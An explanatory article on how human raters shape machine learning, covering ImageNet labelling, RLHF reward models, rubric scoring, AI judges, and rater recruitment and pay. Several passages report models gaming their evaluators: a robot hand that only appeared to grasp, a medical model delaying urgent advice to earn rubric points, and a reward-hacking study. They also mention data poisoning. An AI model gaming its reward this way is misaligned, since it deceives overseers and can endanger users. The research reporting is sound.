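# Human judgement and behaviour in the training and use of machine learning

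## Where people enter the training and use of machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building programs that acquire their behaviour from examples. Such a program, called a model, contains many adjustable values, which a training algorithm changes in small steps until the model's outputs are close to a target. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple calculations. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable values.

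People supply most of the targets that models are trained to match. An image classifier learns to reproduce labels that people attached to photographs. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text that people have written, much of it on the web. That stage alone does not produce a good assistant, because following an instruction is different from continuing a web page. Developers therefore also ask people what a good answer looks like. Raters are people who label, compare, score or correct data or model outputs, for pay or on request. Many papers call them annotators or labelers.

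### Points of entry

The earliest human decisions concern the data. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that shaped computer vision in the 2010s. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and gathered candidate photographs from image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the photographs. A worker saw the definition of a category, such as Burmese cat, beside a batch of photographs and marked the ones that contained it (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

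People can also write the output they want from a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Raters wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, which are the texts a language model responds to. When a prompt asked for a story about a wise frog, the rater wrote the story.

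Writing is slow, though, and there are some behaviours nobody can demonstrate. Few people could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts comes closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore used human comparisons to train the robot. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. After the researchers themselves had answered 900 such queries in under an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

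People test models before release. OpenAI's raters scored InstructGPT's answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an answer made something up or gave harmful advice. The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. The raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The same pool of people trained and tested the model, so the tests could not expose mistakes that all the raters shared. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This was only a partial check, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

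Users come next, and what they type can become training data. Customers typed most of InstructGPT's training prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where a recurring notice told them that their data might be used for training. Users also signal what they think of an answer, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button or asking the same question again in other words.

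Last, people supervise systems as they work. For example, an AI agent may write code on its own while an automatic filter checks for suspicious actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that whenever such a filter would trigger a costly step, a person will eventually have to confirm it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human supervision, builds on Irving and Askell's 2019 case for bringing social scientists into AI safety. It notes that reviewers' attention drifts because nearly everything they see is fine.

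### One judgement, from rater to user and back

The usual way to change a language model using human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still calls it the dominant method of its kind.

Suppose a home baker asks a chatbot why a loaf did not rise. Answer A names two likely causes and explains how to test whether the yeast is alive. Answer B lists a dozen causes in no particular order. A rater prefers A. This preference comparison enters the data as the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. Ouyang and colleagues gathered comparisons faster by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

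Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how good people would find that answer. To connect the numbers with the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

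If 75% of raters prefer answer A, then 0.75 = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), so exp(−gap) = 1/3 and the reward gap is ln 3, about 1.10. A 90% majority would give a gap of ln 9, about 2.20.

The training algorithm, not a person, finds that gap by minimising the average penalty over the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to it. When raters split 75–25 in favour of A, the average penalty is 0.69 at a gap of zero. It rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3, because the reward model then gives A far too high a probability and the choices of the quarter of raters who preferred B incur large penalties. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.10.

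The gap therefore reflects how raters split rather than how much better A is. If three raters in four prefer A, the fitted gap is the same whether they find A slightly clearer or find B dangerous. A single reward also has no meaning on its own, because adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

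Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters still make occasional mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, a 75% majority implies a slightly larger gap between the clips, about 1.25, since some of the dissent is counted as mistakes.

The next step changes the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In InstructGPT, the policy began as GPT-3 after training on the written demonstrations. It then answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers that scored well, while a penalty kept it close to its starting point to prevent it from exploiting quirks of the reward model. No rater labelled these answers. Through this process, a preference for short, ordered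 advice about bread can change how the model explains a squeaking bicycle brake.

Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Coyne points out that the questions about the human role remain nearly the same, because the model still learns from the raters' choices.

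Finally, a model changes how its users behave, and their behaviour helps train later models, which creates a feedback loop. Our baker gets a better answer, comes back, and asks harder questions in a different style. InstructGPT's development is a clear example. Customers seldom gave plain GPT-3 direct instructions because it handled them badly, so OpenAI's raters had to write the first batch themselves. Once an early instruction-following model was available, customers sent it the instructions the project needed, and OpenAI used those prompts to train its successors.

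### Random and systematic error

If someone steps on a bathroom scale ten times, the readings will vary a little. This variation is random error, and averaging the readings removes most of it. A dial set two kilograms too high causes systematic error, which averaging does not remove: the average will be two kilograms too high whether it is taken over ten readings or a thousand.

Raters make both random errors and errors they share with other raters. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a sentence, differ from rater to rater, so pooling answers removes most of them. If each of five raters is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Pooling fails when most raters are wrong about the same item for the same reason. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time,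 which is worse than asking one person.

One photograph in ImageNet was originally labelled Saharan horned viper, but the animal is a sidewinder, an American species that evolved to look almost identical to the viper, except to a specialist. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) established the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from people who cannot tell the two snakes apart would only have made the wrong label look better supported.

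Systematic errors in judging AI outputs probably come from more than a lack of subject knowledge. AISI lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots, and assumes a setting where the model knows more about the task than the person judging it. Raters who cannot tell by reading whether a piece of code will run may each rely on how confident the explanation sounds.

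Experts may disagree because they hold different views of what a good response is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, using a shared rubric (a written list of criteria). Agreement was poor on every measure. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters reproduce each other's scores and near 0 when they do not, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist's scores leaned consistently in one direction, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained this by a coherent view of good care. One put safety first, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third the patient's culture.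 The average of their scores may match none of these views. Three raters are too few to establish how common this is, but their disagreement shows that training and a shared rubric do not always make experts agree.

### From image labels to preferences

Large-scale reliance on paid raters goes back to ImageNet. By August 2014 it held over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, far more than a research group could label alone. An annual competition used 1,000 of these categories, and in 2012 a deep neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this result brought the competition to the attention of industry and academia. The same book describes ImageNet's labelling as part of what the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call ghost work.

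The builders had at least ten workers vote on a first sample of images in each category, and used those votes to work out how much agreement the remaining images needed. Images of cats needed few votes, while images of Burmese cats needed perhaps five. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set by hand, they found five errors, a precision of 99.7%.

Later checks produced very different results. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to compare models. They showed each flagged image to five workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three could see the labelled object. They found 2,916 errors this way, nearly 6% of the set, and the true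 count could only be higher because nobody had checked the images that the algorithm did not flag. Volkov and colleagues then had seven trained annotators check the whole set. They estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of all images deserve more than one label.

Chance cannot explain the gap between these figures. The builders had split one pool of images at random into validation and test sets, so at a 12% error rate the 1,500 hand-checked images should have held about 180 errors, but the checkers found five. Most of the difference must come from how people checked. People asked whether a photograph contains a horned viper are likely to say yes if they see a horned snake, and a second lay checker will tend to agree with the first. Volkov and colleagues had their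 annotators study each group of categories before labelling, and rewrite definitions that did not match the pictures. However, their figure depends on those new definitions, and they concede that their annotators were not wildlife experts and that model suggestions may have influenced them. What counts as a wrong label is therefore less fixed than the three percentages imply.

Labels suit questions with an answer that someone can look up, but they are little use for judging a good backflip or a helpful reply. For such tasks, researchers use preference learning, in which people rate or compare a system's outputs. They had trained simple systems this way for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled up the method in 2017. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, so that people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to a broad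 range of written instructions to train InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors selected by a screening test. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Judging the answers was hard, and two training raters agreed on which was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Since then, the uses of human judgement have multiplied. Besides RLHF and DPO, Jafari and colleagues list safety classifiers that learn from human labels of safe and unsafe text, benchmarks that treat human ratings as the truth, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model does much of the judging, so the human contribution shifts from individual judgements to the rules behind them. Developers have also found that about 1,000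 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, so each expert who supplies them has more influence on the model.

Published accounts of the human part are often incomplete. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on RLHF and related methods and found that their pipelines differ strikingly in whom they recruit, how they word the instructions and how they handle disagreement. The reasons given for these choices are often partial or missing. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between raters in their methods sections, so readers often cannot tell whether raters agreed 90% of the time or 55%.

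Coyne attributes much of the confusion to a failure to ask what raters are for. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. They may be giving evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose decision counts even where the designers disagree. Testing raters against the designers' own answers makes sense when they stand in for the designers, but with a sample of the public it would remove the people whose dissent the sample was meant to capture.

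### What happens to a mistake, and to a manipulation

A person's error in the training data can become a consistent behaviour of the model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters had trouble judging depth and approved this behaviour, so the training algorithm reinforced it. Once the researchers noticed, they fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth visible.

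Greater capability does not stop models from learning people's labelling errors, and it can make the problem worse. On ImageNet photographs with wrong labels, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller ones, and the right label less often. The larger networks had learned the labellers' habits as well as what the objects look like. Anyone who ranks models by the original labels will count that as better performance. Volkov and colleagues estimate that six later test sets built on ImageNet's categories have even higher error rates, 1.7 to 5.8 times that of a comparable part of ImageNet, although the estimate assumes that the two models they used to find errors behave alike on old and new images. RLHF leaves even more room for such errors, because the reward model applies what it learned from raters to every answer the policy tries, and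 training can magnify a small error.

The same mechanism creates a security risk. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and not to human values at large. That group was small, and whoever influences such a group influences the model. A reward model is trained only on raters' choices, so a preference that a competitor paid for looks the same in the data as an honest one. Users can also influence the model when their prompts or ratings are used in training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one user account, which also limits how much a single account can affect the data, but not how much many accounts can affect it together. Deliberately corrupting training data or feedback is called data poisoning, and detecting it is partly a job for human reviewers.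 AISI lists auditing suspected poisoning as a task for which researchers may still have to build the test settings from scratch.

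## Choosing what to ask people, and whether to ask people at all

### What a judgement counts as

Suppose 100 raters read a joke that a chatbot told, and 60 call it offensive. What the developer should do next depends on why it asked them. If the raters were standing in for the developer's own staff, the staff can read the joke and overrule them. If the aim was to learn what the public finds offensive, the developer should train the model on the 60% figure instead of simply labelling the joke offensive. If the developer had agreed to let a sample of the public decide by majority, it has to reject the joke, whatever the staff think of it.

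Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority, and each has its own requirements. Under extension, designers choose people who answer as the designers would, and test them on items the designers have already labelled. OpenAI, for example, used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing InstructGPT's raters. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the answers, because any disagreement is noise around what the designers would have said.

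A developer who wants evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, needs to ask people who know the subject. Agreement among them is a good sign, and taking a majority vote is defensible. To learn a community's opinion, the developer needs a representative sample and should record the percentage who hold each view instead of looking for agreement, because the community may really be split 60–40.

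A developer who gives people the authority to decide also needs a random or representative sample, but must accept the result as binding. The wording should make clear that people are making a decision ("Should the system be able to say this?") rather than providing evidence ("Would most people find this offensive?"). Coyne advises against checking these raters against the designers' answers or against each other. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness, and better statistics cannot resolve the complaint of a minority that loses every vote.

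Confusing the roles can ruin the data. A developer might recruit a varied panel to learn about different kinds of harm, then average the answers, which hides the differences between them. Vague instructions do similar damage. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. One rater may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third what they think the public believes. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, but offers no experiment to test it. Confusing the roles can also mislead the public. If a company credits its standards to an independent panel whose answers its staff kept correcting, it shifts responsibility for any harm onto people who had little control.

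Coyne's remedy is to split the task. People with medical knowledge would judge doses, the designers would settle the model's tone, a community sample would judge offensiveness, and representatives of the public would decide whether the model takes sides in political controversies. Coyne leaves open how much each judgement should count when they conflict.

### Six formats

Once the role is clear, the developer has to choose a format for the answers.

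| Format | What it captures | What it loses | Time and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | Which of a few fixed classes an output belongs to, such as safe or unsafe | How serious a failure is, and anything the classes leave out | Often seconds; an expert if the boundary is technical |
| Preference comparison | Which of two outputs is better overall | The reason, the size of the gap, and whether either output is acceptable | The rater must read both outputs but needs no scale |
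| Numerical score | Where one output stands on a scale | The reason; raters also use the same scale differently | One reading, plus practice in using the scale |
| Rubric | Which named criteria an output meets | Anything missing from the list | Expert time to write the criteria, then quick checks |
| Correction | Where an output is wrong and what should replace it | How serious the error was, and whether a fresh start would be better | Enough skill to repair the output |
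| Demonstration | A complete example of good work | Which errors matter most, and how imperfect answers rank | Usually the slowest; the rater must do the task well |

How long a question format takes people depends heavily on the material. People took about four seconds to compare two of Christiano and colleagues' short robot clips. Reading two 500-word medical answers takes four minutes at 250 words a minute, and checking the facts takes longer.

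Rubrics take the most work at the start. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation. This work is worthwhile when a developer wants to grade many answers to the same prompt, because the criteria apply to all of them, whereas a comparison covers only the two answers the rater saw.

Feedback in one format can also yield another. For example, when a rater corrects an answer, the corrected and original versions form a preference comparison, and the edit shows what made the corrected version better.

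### One answer, four verdicts

A patient writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight two days ago. Answer A says that a blood clot is possible and that long flights raise the risk. It lists the signs that call for an ambulance, suggests resting with the leg raised, and recommends seeing a doctor if the swelling lasts a week. Answer B reads, in full, "This could be a blood clot. Have it examined today."

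A physician asked to label answer A safe or unsafe should choose unsafe, because a suspected clot cannot wait a week. Asked to score it from 1 to 5, the same physician might give it a 3, because nearly everything else in it is right. In a comparison, the result depends on the other answer. The physician would prefer answer B to answer A, but would prefer answer A to one that recommends a deep massage and no doctor, and answer A would then enter the training data as the preferred answer.

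We can borrow the rubric weights that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used to train a model: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to have the leg examined today | 1.0 | No | Yes |
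| Names a blood clot as a possible cause | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that long flights raise the risk | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a way to ease the discomfort | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending massage | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **4.3** | **77%** | **60%** |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one, even though every criterion in the rubric is sensible, because adding up the points lets several minor virtues outweigh one serious failure. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem that quite different patterns of met and unmet criteria can earn the same total. One solution is to penalise serious mistakes heavily. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a criterion can carry a weight as low as −10, so advice to wait a week could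 bring answer A down to zero. But this works only if the rubric's author anticipated that mistake.

Real systems show the same effects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. It also describes a test in which AI judges of a children's medical system agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe when asked for a pass or fail.

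### Replacing the rater

An AI judge is a model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, which introduced the idea of guiding such a judge by written principles. People write the principles, for instance that the better answer is less likely to help someone commit a crime. A model then reads two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits the principles better. Its choices replace the raters' comparisons, and training continues much as before. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI feedback did about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost.

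An AI judge still relies on human judgement in two ways. The principles it applies reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them, and it learned what words like "harmful" mean from text that people wrote. An AI judge has no authority as a representative of the public, because it is not a member of the public, but a representative group of people can write its principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

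For some tasks a program can check the result, so training needs neither a rater nor a judge. If a model writes code to sort a list of numbers, a unit test can run the code on 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

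A checkable reward covers only what somebody chose to check. If no test contains a repeated number, code that wrongly deletes duplicates will get the full reward. No program can confirm that a medical answer is clear, complete and suitably urgent. Rubrics fill some of this gap. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion. Their method uses many criteria and has an AI judge decide whether the answer meets them.

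### How well AI judges match experts

Most of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI judges and people agree most on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared an AI judge with eight trained annotators on 3,864 rubric items and found 95% agreement, though all the answers they judged came from one model. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge at the Mayo Clinic sorted 1,285 exchanges with patients into four classes and matched physicians on 93% of them.

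Ranking whole answers is harder. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges repeated the head-to-head comparisons that medical specialists had made. They generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the others. The paper measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20.

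A rubric seems to help an AI grader agree with physicians. Yan and colleagues had two physicians grade answers to 50 cases. The physicians' scores correlated at 0.54 with those of an AI grader that used a rubric, and at 0.26 with those of one that didn't. With so few cases, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% intervals are about 0.31 to 0.71 with the rubric and about −0.02 to 0.50 without it.

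Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, set a more demanding standard, how often physicians agree with each other. They gave leading models the published rubrics for five clinical tasks. The best model reached the physicians' level on three tasks, for example 91% against 88% on emergency cases. On questions about managing a patient's care, the best model reached 84% and the physicians 95%. A user also cannot know in advance which model to trust. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and Claude only 28%.

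High agreement with experts can also hide the errors that matter most. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe, an AI judge that passes every note agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all 5 unsafe notes. AI judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that eight designs of AI judge were good at spotting added or altered content in clinical notes, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

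Adding more judges does not correct an error they all share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and pooling their votes did not improve agreement. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three AI judges read 95 simulated conversations in which patients pressed a model for care. The panel almost perfectly matched two physicians on whether the model gave in, but it never used the label "avoidance", which the physicians gave to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

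### Are raters becoming marginal?

Some evidence suggests that developers will soon need few raters. A fairly small model that Buckley and colleagues adjusted on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task matched or beat the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel of AI judges came within one point of clinicians' scores 79–93% of the time, depending on the quality being scored, while clinicians came that close to each other 63–93% of the time. That is a lenient test, but it applied equally to both. Replacing experts with a consistent judge may also seem a small loss, since experts can disagree as widely as the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied.

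Models can write the rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The model scored 20.4% when trained on experts' written answers, 23.9% when trained on an AI judge's plain 1–10 scores, 34.8% with rubrics written by clinicians, and 35.9% with rubrics written by a model.

The other side replies that people have moved to an earlier stage, where their mistakes spread further. Those model-written rubrics drew on reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance, and without them the score fell to 32.0%. Cost figures can also leave out expert work. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost of the AI judge for a small training run at about $12, but the run relied on about 3,000 expert-curated criteria.

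Some of the gains may also come from learning what the judge scores highly, because in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments one model, GPT-4o mini, both rewarded the answers in training and graded the final tests. To measure how large this effect can be, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Three stronger models then checked each criterion that the judge newly credited the trained model with meeting. All three rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Often the judge had given full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

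Even the stronger judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, as one would expect from a rubric that mostly rewards mentioning things. All these judges were AI models, so it is still unknown which version physicians would choose.

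Rubrics written by experts have similar gaps. Buckley and colleagues fed GPT-5 four diagnostic cases a few words at a time, and it earned at least 80% of the available points on each after about 40 words. They suspect that such rubrics may reward good guesses as well as sound reasoning. The judge's instructions also matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

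The evidence is consistent with people making far fewer judgements without losing influence. A careless comparison affects one pair of answers, but a careless rubric line affects every answer to that prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues' training method generated 16 answers each time it used a prompt. A flawed principle affects everything the judge reads. Experts therefore achieve more by reviewing rubrics, principles and tests than by adding ratings.

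Experts also need to check what the judge lets through. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, without seeing its verdict. The sample must be large enough to reveal rare failures. If experts check 100 passed answers and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. But in a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judge, and the others used a median of three experts.

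## Recruiting, paying and instructing raters

A developer that needs 50,000 comparisons, or a few hundred good rubrics, usually buys them from a supplier that finds the raters, sets their pay and monitors their work. How the supplier does this affects what raters do, and so what the model learns from them.

### Who does the work

Crowd workers choose small tasks from an online marketplace, as ImageNet's labellers did on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Developers can reach them quickly but know little about them. Outsourced teams stay on one project for longer and have supervisors who can answer questions. Bianet, an Istanbul news site, reported in October 2026 on a consultant who had spent two years in a team of 30 for the Russian search company Yandex. Yandex pays experts less than the American platforms do but has a reputation for steadier work. Even so, an email ended the consultant's project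 without notice.

The fastest growth has been in hiring credentialed professionals. According to Josh Dzieza's March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, ratings from general raters had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable, except in programming, where software can test the result. AI companies therefore began paying professionals in other fields to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. Others grade the rubrics, write ideal answers, or look for "stumpers", which are requests that the client's model fails. Paying people for stumpers probably encourages trick questions and overly strict rubrics, since both make a model fail.

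The main suppliers are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that its network includes more than 100,000 experts, according to the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS, 2026). Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures count different things, and a person can belong to a network without ever getting a task.

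Pay varies even more, as figures from Dzieza, Dagens PS and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, show.

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI trainers in general | $31 on average, $12–25 for simple tasks | Mercor's compilation from salary websites |
| Mercor's contractors | $111 or about $125 on average | Company claims: its website and Foody |
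| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Advertisements |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Advertisements |
| Start-up chief executives at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Offers that Bloomberg reported |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | $21, later $16 | Workers' accounts to Dzieza |
| Labelling in Swedish | €26 or more promised, as little as €3 reported | A recruiter's offer and workers' posts on LinkedIn |

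Raters' earnings depend on their hours as well as their hourly rate. Mercor says on its website that it pays experts over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that is about 250,000 hours of work a week, or a little over eight hours each for 30,000 people. The figures come from different months, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of these people work part-time. One of Bianet's interviewees went from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. At $50 an hour, her weekly income would have dropped from $1,000 to an average of $75.

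Many of these professionals came because their own field had stopped hiring. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports interviews with four journalists who had taken such jobs. Two earned more than they had in journalism and two earned less. People short of work may be excellent raters, but they are poorly placed to refuse an unreasonable deadline or report that the instructions make no sense.

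### Selection tests

Mercor's applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer, and the company claims to accept only 1–2% of them. That rate is weak evidence of quality, because automated interviews cost so little that the company can interview as many people as it likes. Bianet also found applicants with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got hired.

A sample of the real task is a better test of potential raters than an interview, which favours people who talk well about their subject. In a 2015 experiment, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert compared several ways of getting accurate labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Screening workers for the aptitude the task needed, and training them in it, worked better than a well-known bonus scheme.

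Screening raters for one skill may not improve the rest of their work. OpenAI screened the raters who trained InstructGPT, partly on how well they recognised sensitive content, but did not screen a second group that checked the results. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The screening may still have helped, because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random and raters can agree without being accurate. But anyone who pays for a screening test should check whether the people who pass it do better work than the people who fail.

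### Instructions, examples and practice

Instructions tell raters what to do when two good qualities conflict, such as when the more accurate answer is also the ruder one. Without a rule, each rater makes one up. A television producer who worked for Mercor told Dzieza that he had asked his managers careful questions and got back a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". He believed he could lose the job if he guessed wrong. A rater in that position is safer guessing what the manager wants than reporting their own opinion of the answer.

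Worked examples make a rule concrete, but raters also copy incidental features of the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar and colleagues examined 14 language benchmarks whose questions were written by crowd workers. The examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, and the workers reproduced them. Models trained on such data then looked better than they were, because the test questions followed the same patterns. The study concerns writing, but something similar could happen when raters compare answers. If the longer answer wins in every example, a rater may learn to prefer length. An easy remedy is to include a pair in which the shorter answer wins and explain why.

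In a practice round, raters judge items whose answers the developer has already decided, then read an explanation of each answer. This exposes misreadings before they reach the training data, and Mitra and colleagues' result on rater training supports holding such a round. Whether the round is paid matters, because unpaid raters have good reason to rush through it. Dagens PS describes recurring complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests that lead to no work.

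### Hidden test items

Suppliers often mix test items with known answers into the ordinary work without marking them, which gives raters a reason to pay attention to every item. Telling careful raters from poor ones this way takes many test items. Suppose a supplier keeps everyone who gets at least 80% of the test items right. With ten items, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, but one who is right only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 50 items, the chances are 99% and 8%.

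In a 2010 study by Le and colleagues, workers judged whether search results were relevant and received a notice when they got a test item wrong. Both the individual judgements and the majority votes were most accurate when the test items were spread evenly over the possible answers. If nine in ten test items have the answer "relevant", a worker can pass by saying "relevant" whenever in doubt.

Hidden test items need a known answer, so they do not suit a developer who wants raters' own opinions. They should include hard cases, because a rater who guesses at every difficult question can still score very well on easy ones.

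### Paying by the task or by the hour

Payment per task rewards speed, so raters earn less per hour on difficult items. If a task pays $5, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $30 an hour, and one who takes half an hour earns $10. Careful raters therefore earn less unless someone notices their better work. One journalist interviewed by the Reuters Institute worked on these terms for the firm Invisible Technologies and found the competition for assignments exhausting.

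Paying more does not reliably produce better work. In a 2009 study on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts found that workers who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better, apparently because they also thought their work was worth more. A quota scheme, which paid workers only after they had finished a set amount, produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

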